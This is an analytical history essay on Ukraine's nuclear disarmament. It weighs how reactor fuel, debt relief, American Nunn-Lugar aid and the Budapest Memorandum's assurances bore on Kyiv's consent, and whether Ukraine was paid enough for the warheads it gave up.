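The quarrel of May 1996 also suggests that the debt had some value. Ukraine risked an agreement with both Russia and the United States over it, and Russia did not concede the point to get the last warheads, as it might have if the debt had been worthless. This evidence is not conclusive, because governments sometimes quarrel over amounts out of pride.

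The write-off was probably a real payment worth less than its face value, perhaps much less. Ukraine might have preferred $400 million of reactor fuel, but it was not offered fuel for the tactical warheads.

### When American aid could begin

American aid to Ukraine for dismantling came from the Defense Department's Nunn-Lugar programme. Congress gave the programme between $300 million and $400 million a year from 1992 to 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs*. Washington at first expected most of the money to go to Russia. By the end of 1992 President Bush had written to Kravchuk offering Ukraine some of it, and Clinton repeated the offer by telephone just after taking office.

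Under the original offer, aid could start only after the Rada ratified the Lisbon Protocol and approved Ukraine's accession to the NPT. This produced a deadlock, because many deputies wanted to know who would pay for disarmament before they voted for it. In June 1993 the United States changed its position and allowed aid to begin as soon as Ukraine started to deactivate its strategic missiles, which meant removing their warheads.

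The new condition replaced a parliamentary vote with a step the Ukrainian government could take by itself. It was also less demanding, because warheads removed from missiles can be put back. When Les Aspin, the US secretary of defense, visited Kyiv that month, he said that Ukraine could store the warheads temporarily on its own territory before sending them to Russia. The Americans mainly wanted the modern SS-24s out of service. Ukraine's defence minister told them in July that this would be very hard politically, and Aspin replied that leaving the SS-24s out would make it hard to win Senate support for the aid. Ukraine began with 20 of the older SS-19s and started on the SS-24s later in the year.

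Without this change, the money would have arrived much too late, because the Rada did not approve accession to the NPT until November 1994. By then, Ukraine had already sent about 400 warheads to Russia.

The two governments still needed a legal framework, and they signed one on 25 October 1993, during a visit by the US secretary of state, Warren Christopher. More detailed agreements followed in December. According to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1994), an audit of the programme, Ukraine delayed signing the agreement on dismantling missiles and bombers by nearly a year, which held up the first $135 million.

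### Adding up the promises

The American promises to Ukraine are easy to count twice, because two different sums of $175 million appear in them.

In the Trilateral Statement (Clinton administration 1994), the United States promised Ukraine at least $175 million, out of nearly $800 million for Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. When Kravchuk visited Washington seven weeks later, the two presidents announced another $175 million. The Clinton administration's *Joint Statement on Development of U.S.-Ukrainian Friendship and Partnership* (1994) says that the United States had already committed $177 million under the October 1993 agreement, which is almost certainly the "at least $175 million" of the Trilateral Statement. The second $175 million was new money for fiscal years 1994 and 1995 (October 1993 to September 1995).

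| Promise | What it was | Amount to add |
|---|---|---|
| $177 million, October 1993 agreement | Nunn-Lugar aid already committed | $177 million |
| At least $175 million, Trilateral Statement | The same aid, in round figures | None |
| $100 million, March 1994 | New Nunn-Lugar aid for fiscal 1994 | $100 million |
| $75 million, March 1994 | Nunn-Lugar aid the administration would seek for fiscal 1995 | $75 million |
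| Up to $350 million, March 1994 | Economic aid for fiscal 1994 | $350 million |
| Total | | $702 million |

This matches the $700 million that Pifer gives as the total American aid at the time of the visit. About half of it, $352 million, was Nunn-Lugar money. The administration offered the rest to help Ukraine build a market economy and a democracy, and whether that counts as payment for the warheads is debatable. Ukraine would probably not have received so much without the nuclear agreement, but the Joint Statement did not make the economic aid depend on warhead deliveries.

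In November 1994 Clinton promised Ukraine $200 million in assistance for fiscal 1995, but it is unclear whether this included the $75 million from March. Kaplan also says Clinton promised to persuade the International Monetary Fund and the G7 countries to pay for Ukraine's energy imports. In the March statement, the United States had more cautiously offered to lead in raising money from the G7 "to support a comprehensive reform program", so Ukraine would have to reform its economy first.

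### What the United States spent

The Defense Department did not give Ukraine money. It bought equipment and services and delivered those. Its accounts distinguish between funds it planned to use, funds it had obligated (that is, committed in contracts or similar agreements) and funds it had disbursed, meaning actually paid out. GAO gives all three for Ukraine in June 1994, in millions of dollars:

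| Purpose | Planned | Obligated | Disbursed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminating strategic arms | 185.0 | 4.67 | 0.03 |
| Converting arms factories to civilian work | 40.0 | 5.38 | 0 |
| Accounting for and protecting nuclear material | 12.5 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Reactor safety | 11.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Science and technology centre | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Export controls | 7.3 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Response to nuclear emergencies | 5.0 | 2.00 | 0 |
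| Communications link | 2.4 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Total | 273.2 | 12.21 | 0.03 |

The planned total is close to the $277 million that the United States had promised through fiscal 1994, which is further evidence that the January and October figures referred to the same money. About two thirds of the total was for eliminating strategic arms. Most of the rest would have been useful to Ukraine even if it had never had missiles, so the Nunn-Lugar aid did more than reimburse the costs of disarmament.

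By 21 June 1994 Ukraine had sent at least 180 warheads to Russia, but the United States had spent only $30,000 on aid. That figure probably understates the help Ukraine had received. At Ukraine's urgent request, the Defense Department had already delivered cranes, communications equipment and saws, as well as fuel and vehicles for moving the warheads. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1996) also warned that the programme's financial reports lagged behind the work. Even so, the aid was plainly very slow.

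The United States caused part of the delay. In the programme's first two years Congress provided no new money but let the Defense Department transfer up to $400 million a year from its other accounts. Officials had trouble finding accounts to take the money from, and in 1993 their authority to transfer $212 million for all four countries expired unused. Ukraine was also slow. Besides its delay over the dismantling agreement, it had not answered American proposals for meetings about the communications link and the emergency equipment.

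The programme's total disbursements across the four countries then rose quickly, from about $50 million by June 1994 to $177 million by May 1995 and $504 million by May 1996. By August 1996 the Defense Department had notified Congress of plans to spend $267 million on dismantling in Ukraine, more than it planned for dismantling in Russia. Its other projects in Ukraine, at about $120 million, brought the total to about $387 million, slightly more than the $352 million promised in March 1994. Ukraine may have benefited from a dispute between Washington and Moscow over biological weapons. Because the president could not certify that Russia was complying with its obligations on these weapons, the Defense Department moved $60 million from destroying Russian chemical weapons to dismantling work in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan.

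Two months after Ukraine gave up its last warhead, the United States had paid out roughly $150 million of the planned $387 million in aid, or two fifths, if dismantling money was paid out at the same rate in Ukraine as in all four countries together. Across the four, the programme had paid out a third of the dismantling money it had notified to Congress. For the other projects in Ukraine, GAO lists payments of about $62 million, two thirds of which went on converting arms factories.

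The delay in American dismantling aid was less dangerous for Ukraine than a delay in fuel deliveries would have been, even though it makes the agreement look like a bad bargain. Most of the expensive work of destroying silos could begin only after the warheads were gone. The United States also still had a reason to pay, because it wanted the silos and bombers destroyed and START I would remain unfulfilled until Ukraine destroyed them.

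Because the aid came as goods and services, some of the money went to contractors. GAO's audit and its 1996 successor break down the funds by project and country, not by the supplier's nationality, so they do not show how much American companies received. At least some went to Ukrainian firms, including one that won the contract to design a plant for neutralising SS-19 missiles. Under the agreement on converting arms factories, the Defense Department had awarded two contracts worth $15 million by mid-1994, one of which was to employ about 300 workers and produce about 300 homes.

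The governments also disagreed widely about the cost of dismantling. American officials planned to cover over 70 percent of the estimated cost for Ukraine's missiles and bombers. If they meant the $185 million in the table, their estimate was at most about $265 million. The Ukrainian deputy prime minister's figure of $3.8 billion was fourteen times as high. He must have been counting much more than the physical destruction, or asking for more than he expected to get.

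In 1996 GAO concluded that Ukraine probably could not have met its START I obligations without American help, and that this help had enabled it to return all its warheads by June. By then the United States had helped to complete the SS-19 plant, hired a contractor to destroy the silos and provided storage for nearly 4,000 tonnes of liquid rocket fuel. GAO was sceptical about much of the Nunn-Lugar programme, and in 1994 it criticised officials for exaggerating how much Russia needed the programme to meet its START I obligations. It did not make this criticism about Ukraine, which lacked Russia's dismantling plants.

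The SS-24s took longer. START I required Ukraine to destroy their silos but not the missiles themselves, and in 1996 the government was still considering whether to keep the missiles for launching satellites. Ukraine destroyed the last silo in October 2001. When Pifer wrote in 2011, the missiles were in pieces, and the Americans and Ukrainians had spent years working out how to remove the solid fuel.

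## Whether compensation secured Ukraine's consent

Ukraine gave up its warheads and received reactor fuel, debt relief and American aid. It does not follow that it gave them up because of the payments. Someone who says that compensation secured Ukraine's consent could mean any of the following:

- Compensation was the reason Ukraine disarmed. Without the prospect of payment, it would have tried to remain a nuclear power.
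- Compensation was a necessary condition. Ukraine had other reasons to disarm, but it would not have sent all its strategic warheads to Russia unless somebody paid for the uranium.
- Compensation affected timing and domestic acceptance. Ukraine would have disarmed anyway, but later or after a harder fight in the Rada.

There is little evidence that compensation was the reason Ukraine gave up its warheads, but fairly good evidence that it affected the timing and acceptance of the deal. It is harder to tell whether compensation was necessary, because Russia was offering fuel for the strategic warheads from January 1993, and Ukraine never had to choose between keeping them and giving them up for nothing.

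The tactical warheads are the closest thing to a test of whether Ukraine would disarm without payment, since all of them had left by May 1992. But Ukraine's leaders may not have fully consented to their removal. Sinovets makes this point in *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025), citing *Inheriting the Bomb*, Budjeryn's archival history of Ukraine's disarmament. According to Sinovets, the book shows that the Ukrainian defence ministry, then under heavy Russian influence, could resume the shipments without the civilian leaders' agreement.

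### A decision older than the offer

Ukraine had committed to disarming before anyone offered it fuel. The Rada declared its support for non-nuclear status in July 1990 and repeated the pledge in October 1991, and the government signed the Lisbon Protocol in May 1992. A senior Ukrainian diplomat later told Pifer that after Lisbon the country was on a path to giving up all the weapons, and only the terms remained open. In February 1993 a Foreign Ministry memorandum argued for giving up both the warheads and the missiles, and the Defence Ministry and the president's staff largely agreed.

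Robin Möser, a historian who took part in the discussion of Budjeryn's book, concludes that Ukraine never seriously questioned whether to disarm, only how and when. Sinovets is less sure. She interviewed Kravchuk in 2016 and believes he was interested in exploring a Ukrainian deterrent when he stopped the shipments of tactical warheads in March 1992. If so, he seems to have dropped the idea by the time of the Lisbon Protocol, eight months before Russia offered any fuel.

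Some Ukrainians expected something in return for the weapons well before there was an offer. In January 1992, the deputy Serhiy Holovaty said the Rada must get something for them because of how Russia had treated Ukraine in financial matters. *An Annotated Chronology of Post-Soviet Nuclear Disarmament 1991-1994* quotes him as saying, "We don't want to be the fool." He also asked the United States to take account of "the psychological factor". Holovaty was describing what his colleagues would accept, and his remarks do not suggest that the Rada wanted to keep the weapons for their own sake.

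### The Massandra summit

The September 1993 summit is the best available test of whether the fuel alone was enough to secure Ukraine's consent, because Russia and Ukraine had already agreed on nearly the same formula that appeared in January 1994.

Russia and Ukraine had agreed in August on everything except the date by which the warheads would leave. Dubinin and the Russian atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, had gone to Kyiv and reached the agreement within two days. Ukraine would send all the warheads to Russia and receive fuel assemblies, and Russia would recover its costs by selling part of the uranium. When Dubinin took the drafts to London later that month, American experts admitted that they had not expected the two countries to agree without American mediation. In his memoir in Russia in Global Affairs, Dubinin recalls that the experts congratulated the negotiators and found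 nothing to add.

Yeltsin and Kravchuk met at Massandra, in Crimea, on 3 September. They approved the drafts and agreed that the warheads would leave within 24 months after the Rada ratified START I. They put this last point in a separate confidential protocol, which stated that Ukraine would remove "all" the warheads of the strategic forces on its territory.

The presidents also announced a settlement of their dispute over the Black Sea Fleet. Russia would cancel $2.5 billion of Ukraine's energy debt in exchange for Ukraine's share of the ships, and would lease the port at Sevastopol. *The view from Kiev*, a report published that November in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, notes that two earlier settlements of the dispute had failed. The two countries had agreed only in June to divide the fleet equally. Zablotskyi, a Ukrainian naval expert, writes that the Russians turned the Massandra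 talks into an ultimatum by demanding immediate repayment of Ukraine's gas debt. The $2.5 billion offered for the ships was over three times the illustrative value of the uranium in the strategic warheads, so the fuel was the smaller part of the deal Kravchuk had to defend at home.

The nuclear agreement began to fail at the summit. Kostyantyn Morozov, the defence minister, criticised it in front of both delegations. Kravchuk's foreign policy adviser, Anton Buteyko, then altered the confidential protocol by hand, crossing out "all" and limiting the promise to warheads of the forces "falling under the treaty", meaning START I. Kravchuk had claimed in July that START I did not cover the 46 SS-24 missiles, and on that reading the change would have let Ukraine keep their 460 warheads. Ukrainian and Russian officials still dispute whether Buteyko made the change before or after the two sides had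 finalised and initialled the text.

A Kyiv newspaper printed a photocopy of the altered protocol on 9 September. Russia protested, then annulled the document when the Ukrainians would not restore the original wording. Kravchuk's critics in the Rada meanwhile accused him of giving up too much for too little.

Yuriy Kostenko, who lost his post as chief negotiator shortly before the summit, calls the agreement a surrender in The Ukrainian Week's interview *Yuriy Kostenko* (2024). He values Ukraine's nuclear weapons at over $100 billion. Someone who believed that figure would be unlikely to change his mind in return for fuel worth several hundred million dollars.

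Neither Buteyko's changes nor Russia's protest concerned the fuel. In a letter written after the summit and held by the National Security Archive, a Russian leader with authority over the ministries says he has told the atomic energy ministry to start preparing a contract for fuel deliveries to Ukraine in 1994. Russia was evidently still willing to supply the fuel, but the agreement collapsed anyway. Offering fuel for the strategic warheads was therefore not enough to secure Ukraine's consent.

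Dubinin and other Russian officials believed that the two countries had come close to an agreement and would eventually have reached one without the Americans. Pifer reports that Ukrainian officials strongly disagreed at the time, and that former negotiators were still arguing about it in 2008. Most of the January terms came from Dubinin's drafts, which partly supports his view. But the main dispute was over whether Ukraine would give up all its warheads, and the Massandra deal could take effect only if the Rada ratified START I. By Dubinin's own account, when Kravchuk asked the Rada to ratify his package in November, he needed 221 votes and got fewer than 170. Some deputies might have voted differently if the agreement had survived, though its reception in September makes this doubtful.

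### What had changed by January 1994

The table compares the two agreements. The Massandra column covers the nuclear drafts and the protocol that Dubinin describes, as well as the deal on the fleet.

| Term | Massandra, September 1993 | Moscow, January 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic warheads | Equivalent fuel, less costs | Equivalent fuel, less costs, with 100 tonnes of LEU in ten months |
| Tactical warheads | Not in the drafts | Debt relief, by private letter |
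| Deadline | 24 months after ratification, in a confidential protocol | 1 June 1996, in a private letter |
| Security | Not in the drafts | Promise of American, Russian and British assurances |
| American money | None | At least $175 million for Ukraine and a $60 million advance to Russia |
| Broker | None | The United States |
| Other business | Sale of Ukraine's share of the fleet | None |

The deadline hardly changed between the Massandra protocol and January 1994. If the Rada had ratified the Massandra terms on 3 February 1994, the last warhead would have had to leave by February 1996, four months earlier than Kravchuk promised in January. The Massandra protocol was also confidential until somebody leaked it. In January Ukraine even gave up the ability to postpone the deadline by delaying ratification.

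Several other terms had also been available for some time. Yeltsin told Kravchuk in January 1993 that Russia would give security guarantees. American and Ukrainian diplomats were discussing the wording of American assurances in the autumn of 1992, and Pifer says it was very close to the final text. President Bush had offered dismantling aid by the end of that year. In January 1994 Ukraine got all of these together in a public document signed by the American president.

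The American role mattered partly because the Ukrainians did not trust Russia and expected the United States to be, in Pifer's words, "a friend in court". They had also worried that Washington would lose interest once the warheads were gone. In October 1993 Warren Christopher spent much of his visit to Kyiv on economic reform and American aid, and Pifer thinks it was more than a coincidence that the final progress came after that trip.

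Washington also had a reason to want an agreement. According to the National Security Archive, Clinton's national security adviser, Anthony Lake, told him it would be the Moscow summit's "crowning achievement". When Clinton stopped in Kyiv on 12 January, Kravchuk was having second thoughts. Clinton told him privately that if he backed out, he might no longer be welcome in Moscow, and that doing so could wreck the talks and badly damage relations with the United States. Kravchuk agreed to go ahead. The next evening Clinton also had to talk Yeltsin out of reopening the terms. Buteyko, who had altered the Massandra protocol, arrived in Moscow that night with instructions to finish the text.

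One important new term, Russia's promise of debt relief for the uranium in Ukraine's tactical warheads, was itself a form of compensation. Pifer recalls that Ukrainian officials were adamant that there would be no deal unless Ukraine received something for that uranium, and the deal went through once Russia made the promise. The failure at Massandra therefore shows that fuel for the strategic warheads was not enough, but it does not show that compensation as a whole was unimportant. The Ukrainians may have been bluffing, but Russia conceded before anyone could find out.

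### The Rada's votes

On 18 November 1993 the Rada ratified START I on conditions that neither Washington nor Moscow would accept. It rejected the article of the Lisbon Protocol that committed Ukraine to joining the NPT, and claimed ownership of the weapons. It agreed to eliminate only 36 percent of the missiles and bombers and 42 percent of the warheads, which officials had apparently calculated as Ukraine's share of the reductions under the treaty. That would have left Ukraine with about 1,100 strategic warheads. The Rada also made their elimination depend on security guarantees and financial assistance, and demanded compensation for the uranium in the tactical warheads.

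The deputies had known about the fuel offer since at least September, but it did not persuade them to ratify without conditions. This is further evidence that fuel alone was insufficient.

Eleven weeks later the Rada voted 260 to 3 to ratify the treaty without the conditions. After the November vote Kravchuk had talked of submitting the treaty to a new parliament, but the same deputies changed their position.

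The Rada first demanded compensation and then ratified without demanding it. This could mean that compensation was not necessary, or that the Rada withdrew its conditions because it had obtained a good part of what it asked for. Kravchuk's appeal to the deputies supports the second reading. He had asked them to treat their conditions as met, and he wrote in his letter of 24 January that the government had opened the negotiations "for the purpose of implementing" the November resolution. A former Ukrainian diplomat also told Pifer that the November conditions had in effect been a list of the issues Ukraine needed to resolve.

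The deputies did not get everything they wanted. They sought guarantees but got a promise of assurances, which would take effect only after Ukraine joined the NPT. They had asked for compensation for the tactical warheads, but the public documents did not mention such compensation. They also gave up on keeping more than half of the strategic warheads, which Kostenko and his allies had presented as a matter of national interest.

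The Rada kept some leverage too. Dubinin records that in February 1994 it told the government to work harder on agreements that would fulfil the November 1993 resolution. It also failed to pass a bill on joining the NPT, and agreed to that irreversible legal step only in November 1994, after Russia had begun to compensate Ukraine.

Pressure on the Rada also increased between the two votes, so the improved terms alone cannot explain the second result. Clinton telephoned Kravchuk to complain about the November resolution, and Russia refused to recognise it. Vladimir Zhirinovsky's nationalist party did well in the Russian parliamentary elections of December 1993, which alarmed many Ukrainians and made good relations with the West seem more urgent.

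The votes may also not show what the deputies wanted. American officials sometimes wondered whether the Rada and the president were quietly coordinating, with the Rada making threats and the president offering the compromise. If they were, the November conditions were an initial bargaining position. Pifer asked a former senior Ukrainian official about this in 2019 and writes that the man "deftly avoided" answering.

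### Belarus and Kazakhstan

Belarus and Kazakhstan also had Soviet strategic weapons, and both agreed to give them up before anyone had settled what they would receive.

Belarus agreed to disarm more readily than Ukraine. It ratified START I in February 1993 and joined the NPT in mid-1993, about six months before the Trilateral Statement recognised that it should be compensated. By the end of 1994, 45 of its 81 missiles had gone to Russia.

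Kazakhstan hesitated more. In September 1991 its president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, said at a news conference with James Baker that his country would not renounce nuclear weapons. Early in 1992 he was following Ukraine's position closely, but by May he again favoured non-nuclear status. Kazakhstan ratified START I on 2 July 1992, half a year before Russia offered Ukraine fuel, and joined the NPT on 14 February 1994, a month after the Trilateral Statement. START I may have made the choice easier, because it required the Soviet side to halve its 308 launchers for the heavy SS-18 missile, and eliminating the 104 in Kazakhstan covered two thirds of that reduction.

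In January 1994, the three presidents promised Kazakhstan and Belarus "fair and timely compensation" without giving an amount or a date. Neither Pifer nor Dubinin reports what either country eventually received. Both countries formally committed to disarm without a settled price, so not every post-Soviet state required compensation before it would agree to disarm. Kazakhstan stopped its warhead deliveries for a time in early 1994 over payment for the uranium, but this dispute affected when the warheads moved, not whether the country would become non-nuclear.

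Two things limit the comparison. Belarus and Kazakhstan could let Ukraine do the bargaining and then ask for similar treatment, so they gave up less by committing early than it might appear. They also got on better with Russia. Möser cites Budjeryn's finding that each state's willingness to give up its claim depended heavily on "the quality of their relationship with Russia". Ukraine was in dispute with Russia over Crimea, the fleet, gas and the division of Soviet property, and it took the most assertive position of the three. Ukraine would have seen leaving the price open, as Belarus was willing to do, as losing another asset to Russia.

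### Security assurances

If payment was not the main reason for Ukraine's consent, there are several other possible explanations, and many Ukrainians would put security first. The Rada demanded security guarantees, and Kostenko says Ukraine should have disarmed only in exchange for something as solid as NATO membership.

What Ukraine received was the Budapest Memorandum, which the United States, Russia, Britain and Ukraine signed on 5 December 1994. In it the three nuclear powers undertook to:

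- respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders;
- refrain from the threat or use of force against Ukraine, except in self-defence or otherwise in accordance with the UN Charter;
- refrain from using economic coercion to gain advantages over it;
- seek immediate action by the UN Security Council if Ukraine became a victim of aggression, or of a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used";
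- not use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, unless it attacked them or their allies together with a nuclear-weapon state.

The four signatories also agreed to consult if questions arose about these commitments. France and China separately gave parallel assurances, and Belarus and Kazakhstan received similar memoranda.

Most of the assurances in the Budapest Memorandum repeated earlier commitments. The promises about borders, force and coercion came from the Helsinki Final Act, the 1975 declaration on European security, and the United States had already promised all non-nuclear members of the NPT not to use nuclear weapons against them. The duty to consult was new, and Pifer reports that it was very important to Kyiv. The memorandum does not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine.

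In July 1993 Borys Tarasyuk, the Ukrainian deputy foreign minister, proposed a treaty on security guarantees, which the Americans firmly resisted. American officials insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" would have suggested a commitment like the one to NATO allies and might have required the Senate's approval. Ukrainian and Russian use a single word for both, so the Americans stated for the negotiating record that this word meant "assurance" wherever it appeared in the Trilateral Statement. The other delegations confirmed this.

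Kyiv still valued the memorandum and published it among Ukraine's international treaties. Budjeryn argued at a book launch that Ukraine had defended its interests hard and won valuable concessions in negotiating it, according to *Inheriting the Bomb* (2023), a page from VCDNP, a Vienna research centre on disarmament. The assurances were probably at least as important politically as the fuel. But the text, like the fuel, was on offer for over a year before Ukraine accepted, so the assurances were not enough by themselves either. Ukraine also sent several hundred warheads to Russia before anyone signed the memorandum, whereas it stopped the trains carrying them in March 1994 when the fuel was late.

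### An arsenal that was wearing out

Other accounts stress how hard the weapons would have been to keep. Shortly after independence, officers of the 43rd Rocket Army, which operated the missiles in Ukraine, spent a day reviewing the problems with officials from the foreign and defence ministries. The warheads had a service life of no more than 10 to 15 years, and many would expire before 2000. They needed fresh tritium, a radioactive gas that boosts the explosion and decays over time. Ukraine had no test site and no data from Soviet tests, so it could not be confident that ageing warheads would work. The officers and officials expected a nuclear infrastructure to cost billions of dollars, possibly tens of billions. The government never publicised this review, perhaps because doing so would have weakened its bargaining position.

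Kuchma gave a much higher figure when he urged the Rada to approve the NPT in November 1994, saying that setting up the full production of nuclear weapons would cost $160 billion to $200 billion over ten years. He was trying to win a vote, so the figure may be inflated. Earlier that year, Mikhailov had valued Russia's whole nuclear complex at about $5 billion, although the value of an existing industry in a collapsed economy is a poor guide to the cost of building a new one. Budjeryn points out that Ukraine mined uranium but could not enrich it, and that its plans for an enrichment plant never went beyond a feasibility study.

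Sinovets adds an industrial reason. Ukrainian factories had specialised in land-based missiles with several warheads, and START II's planned ban on these missiles removed much of the economic case for keeping the warheads.

The arsenal's cost and short life explain why Ukraine would not have remained a nuclear power for long, but not why it agreed in January 1994, because a country can hold ageing warheads for a few years without replacing them. If anything, they help to explain why compensation appealed to Kyiv. The warheads were losing military value every year, while the uranium-235 inside them, with a half-life of some 700 million years, would be just as good for fuel in 2010. Russia was offering to pay for the uranium, but Ukraine could demand payment only while Moscow and Washington were still anxious about the weapons.

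### Isolation and pressure

Kravchuk gave fear of isolation as a reason. He called the November vote "a major political mistake" and later said that Ukraine had been on the brink of an economic blockade. Ukrainian officials wanted ties with the United States and Europe to counterbalance Russia, and needed Western support for loans. Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes*, a retrospective based on Pifer's work, credits Kyiv with avoiding the pariah status that North Korea and Iran acquired through their nuclear programmes.

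Budjeryn's version of this argument emphasises the NPT's rules more than threats. The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Inheriting the Bomb* summarises her thesis as being that Ukraine failed to change the terms of its disarmament because the NPT was "too comprehensive a regime" for a new state to challenge under heavy diplomatic pressure. Almost every government Ukraine wanted to join on equal terms belonged to the treaty, which made no provision for a country in its position.

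Sinovets considers American and Russian pressure crucial, and there was plenty of it. Washington made a visit by Kravchuk depend on progress with the missiles, hinted in 1992 that aid would depend on the warheads, and threatened a serious breach in January 1994. Kostenko goes further and argues that Moscow wrote the whole plan for Ukraine's disarmament. He says that Les Aspin, the US defense secretary, was ready during a visit in June 1993 to cooperate with Kyiv on a gradual reduction instead. This does not fit well with Pifer's account, in which Aspin used that visit to press for the early deactivation of Ukraine's most modern missiles. Kostenko and Pifer both took part in the events and have positions to defend, but American policy in the following months looks much closer to Pifer's account.

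If Ukraine was able to resist pressure, then pressure alone cannot explain its consent. Budjeryn concludes that keeping the weapons was a real but very risky option for Ukraine, and that the country chose to disarm in its own interest. The Rada's vote in November 1993 shows at least that Ukraine could refuse, for a time, what the United States and Russia wanted. Refusing for longer would have meant giving up the aid and the relationships that Ukrainian governments had been seeking since independence.

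### How much the money did

Pifer gives money a modest role, listing it as one of five factors behind the success of the talks and saying that it "facilitated moving the trilateral process along". The others are a solution that met each side's minimum requirements, a willingness to be practical, the use of summits as deadlines, and an understanding of the other side's needs. He helped to negotiate the Statement, so he may be inclined to credit diplomacy over circumstances such as the state of the warheads. Rose Gottemoeller, who worked on the agreement at the White House, takes a similar view in *Partners in Preventing Nuclear Proliferation?* (2002). She attributes the result to "the right combination of incentives and demands" and to lucky timing, since all three governments badly wanted something from the deal.

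Neither of them claims that Ukraine sold its weapons for fuel. But Pifer counts compensation for the uranium among Ukraine's minimum requirements, and says the talks would have failed if Russia and the United States had not taken those requirements seriously. This implies that compensation was necessary for the January 1994 agreement, but not that it was necessary for Ukraine's disarmament.

If Russia had refused to pay anything, Kravchuk would have had to ask the Rada to hand over the strategic warheads on the same terms as the tactical ones, terms to which it had specifically objected. He would probably have lost, and START I would have remained blocked. The warheads would have kept ageing in Ukrainian silos and bunkers while Ukraine ran short of money and Russia and the United States continued to press it. A worse bargain a few years later seems more likely than a lasting Ukrainian nuclear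 force. Those years would still have been dangerous, with Ukraine and Russia quarrelling over Crimea and unable to agree on who should maintain the warheads.

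## Whether Ukraine was paid enough

The price Ukraine accepted for its warheads in January 1994 may still have been unfair, even though waiting would probably have got it a worse one. Some Ukrainians objected to the price from the first day. As the presidents signed the Trilateral Statement, Ivan Zayets, who led the opposition group Narodna Rada in parliament, said that Kravchuk had "shamefully surrendered to American and Russian pressure". According to Deseret News, American officials believed that the agreement met the group's objections. Whether Ukraine received enough depends on what the payment had to make up for.

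### Four standards of compensation

Suppose a town wants to demolish a workshop to widen a road. It could base its offer to the owner on any of four amounts:

- **The market price of the material.** Dealers would pay $10,000 for the bricks and timber.
- **The owner's loss.** Without the workshop the owner is $150,000 worse off, after subtracting the repairs and taxes she no longer has to pay.
- **The replacement cost.** An equivalent workshop elsewhere would cost $300,000 to build.
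- **The gain to those who want it gone.** The wider road is worth $2 million to the town.

If the owner is free to refuse, she and the town can both benefit from any price between her loss of $150,000 and the town's gain of $2 million. The price of the bricks doesn't affect that range. Her loss can't exceed the $300,000 replacement cost, since she could always rebuild. If a new workshop would be worth less than that to her, her loss is smaller too.

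In 1994 the governments based Ukraine's fuel compensation only on the market price of the uranium. They added nothing for the warheads' value as weapons, the cost of replacing them, or the value of their removal to Moscow and Washington. American aid covered some of the cost of dismantling, and the security assurances responded to Ukraine's loss of protection, but neither was payment for what Ukraine gave up.

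### The ledger

Two Ukrainian sources give figures that the American accounts lack. One is the journalist Olena Zvarych's investigation, *How Ukraine voluntarily agreed to denuclearization, giving russia weapons for today’s war*. The other is the Verkhovna Rada's *Theft in the Armed Forces of Ukraine in 2004-2017* (2019), in which a parliamentary commission examined how Ukraine had lost so much of its military strength before 2014.

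The tables value uranium at the American contract price, about $24 million per tonne of HEU or $780 per kilogram of LEU.

| Ukraine received | Amount | Status | In return for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel by December 1994 | 102 tonnes of LEU, worth about $80 million | Paid; value estimated | Uranium in strategic warheads |
| Reactor fuel in total | 480 to 950 tonnes of LEU, worth $370 million to $740 million | Estimated | Uranium in strategic warheads |
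| Cancelled debt | $400 million to $520 million | Promised; payment disputed | Uranium in tactical warheads |
| Cancelled gas debt, late 1990s | $275 million | Reported as paid | Bombers and cruise missiles |
| Nunn-Lugar aid | $352 million | Promised by March 1994 | Mostly dismantling |
| Nunn-Lugar aid by August 1996 | About $150 million | Paid; amount estimated | Mostly dismantling and factory conversion |
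| Economic aid | Up to $350 million | Promised for fiscal 1994 | Economic and political reform |

| Ukraine gave up | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| About 31 tonnes of HEU in strategic warheads | $750 million | Estimated |
| About 35 tonnes of HEU in tactical warheads | $850 million | Estimated |
| Plutonium | No lawful buyer | Unpaid |
| Missile silos, launchers and their infrastructure | At least $100 billion | Critics' estimate; unpaid |
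| Eight Tu-160 bombers sent to Russia | $2 billion if new | Estimated |
| Whatever protection the weapons gave | No agreed value | Assurances promised |

Only the fuel and the debt relief for the tactical warheads were payment for uranium. The $60 million American advance does not appear because it went to Russia. Zvarych gives a higher total for Nunn-Lugar aid, about $520 million, but none of that aid was payment for uranium either.

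The figure for the tactical warheads comes from the commission's estimate, reported by Zvarych, that all of Ukraine's warheads contained 66.49 tonnes of highly enriched material. Subtracting the illustrative 31 tonnes for the strategic warheads leaves about 35 tonnes for the tactical ones. The 66.49-tonne total is plausible because it works out at about 14 kg for each of some 4,800 warheads, close to the average that outside experts use.

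At the contract price, 66.49 tonnes of HEU was worth about $1.6 billion. If Russia delivered fuel at the Annex's apparent rate and the debt it cancelled was worth the full $450 million, Ukraine received about $1.2 billion, or three quarters of the uranium's value. Processing costs could explain the difference. If Russia delivered only at the slower rate of late 1994 and the cancelled debt was worthless, Ukraine received less than a quarter of the uranium's value. Even by the standard the governments chose, whether Ukraine was paid enough depends on whether Russia paid what it had promised.

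### Whether Russia honoured the uranium payment

The evidence that the fuel arrived is fairly good. Pifer reports regular shipments, and critics mostly complain about how little Ukraine received, not that the fuel failed to arrive. Zvarych writes that Ukraine got 1,800 "fuel elements" containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, for about $70 million. That is about $700 per kilogram, not far below the American price, so the total is low because the quantity was small.

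But Russia had already delivered that much by December 1994, and warhead shipments continued for another year and a half. The number of elements also suggests a larger total. If they were fuel assemblies, 1,800 of the small type used at Chornobyl would contain nearly 200 tonnes, and 1,800 of the Zaporizhzhia type would contain over 700. Zvarych's two numbers are therefore very unlikely to both describe the whole payment.

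The Rada's commission could not determine whether Ukraine was paid enough. It asked the government to establish the number, weight and cost of the assemblies that Russia had supplied, and to report by 31 July 2019. It also complained that officials had withheld some documents and destroyed others. According to Zvarych, the commission found that 2,883 tactical warheads were recorded as leaving Ukraine but only 2,663 arrived in Russia.

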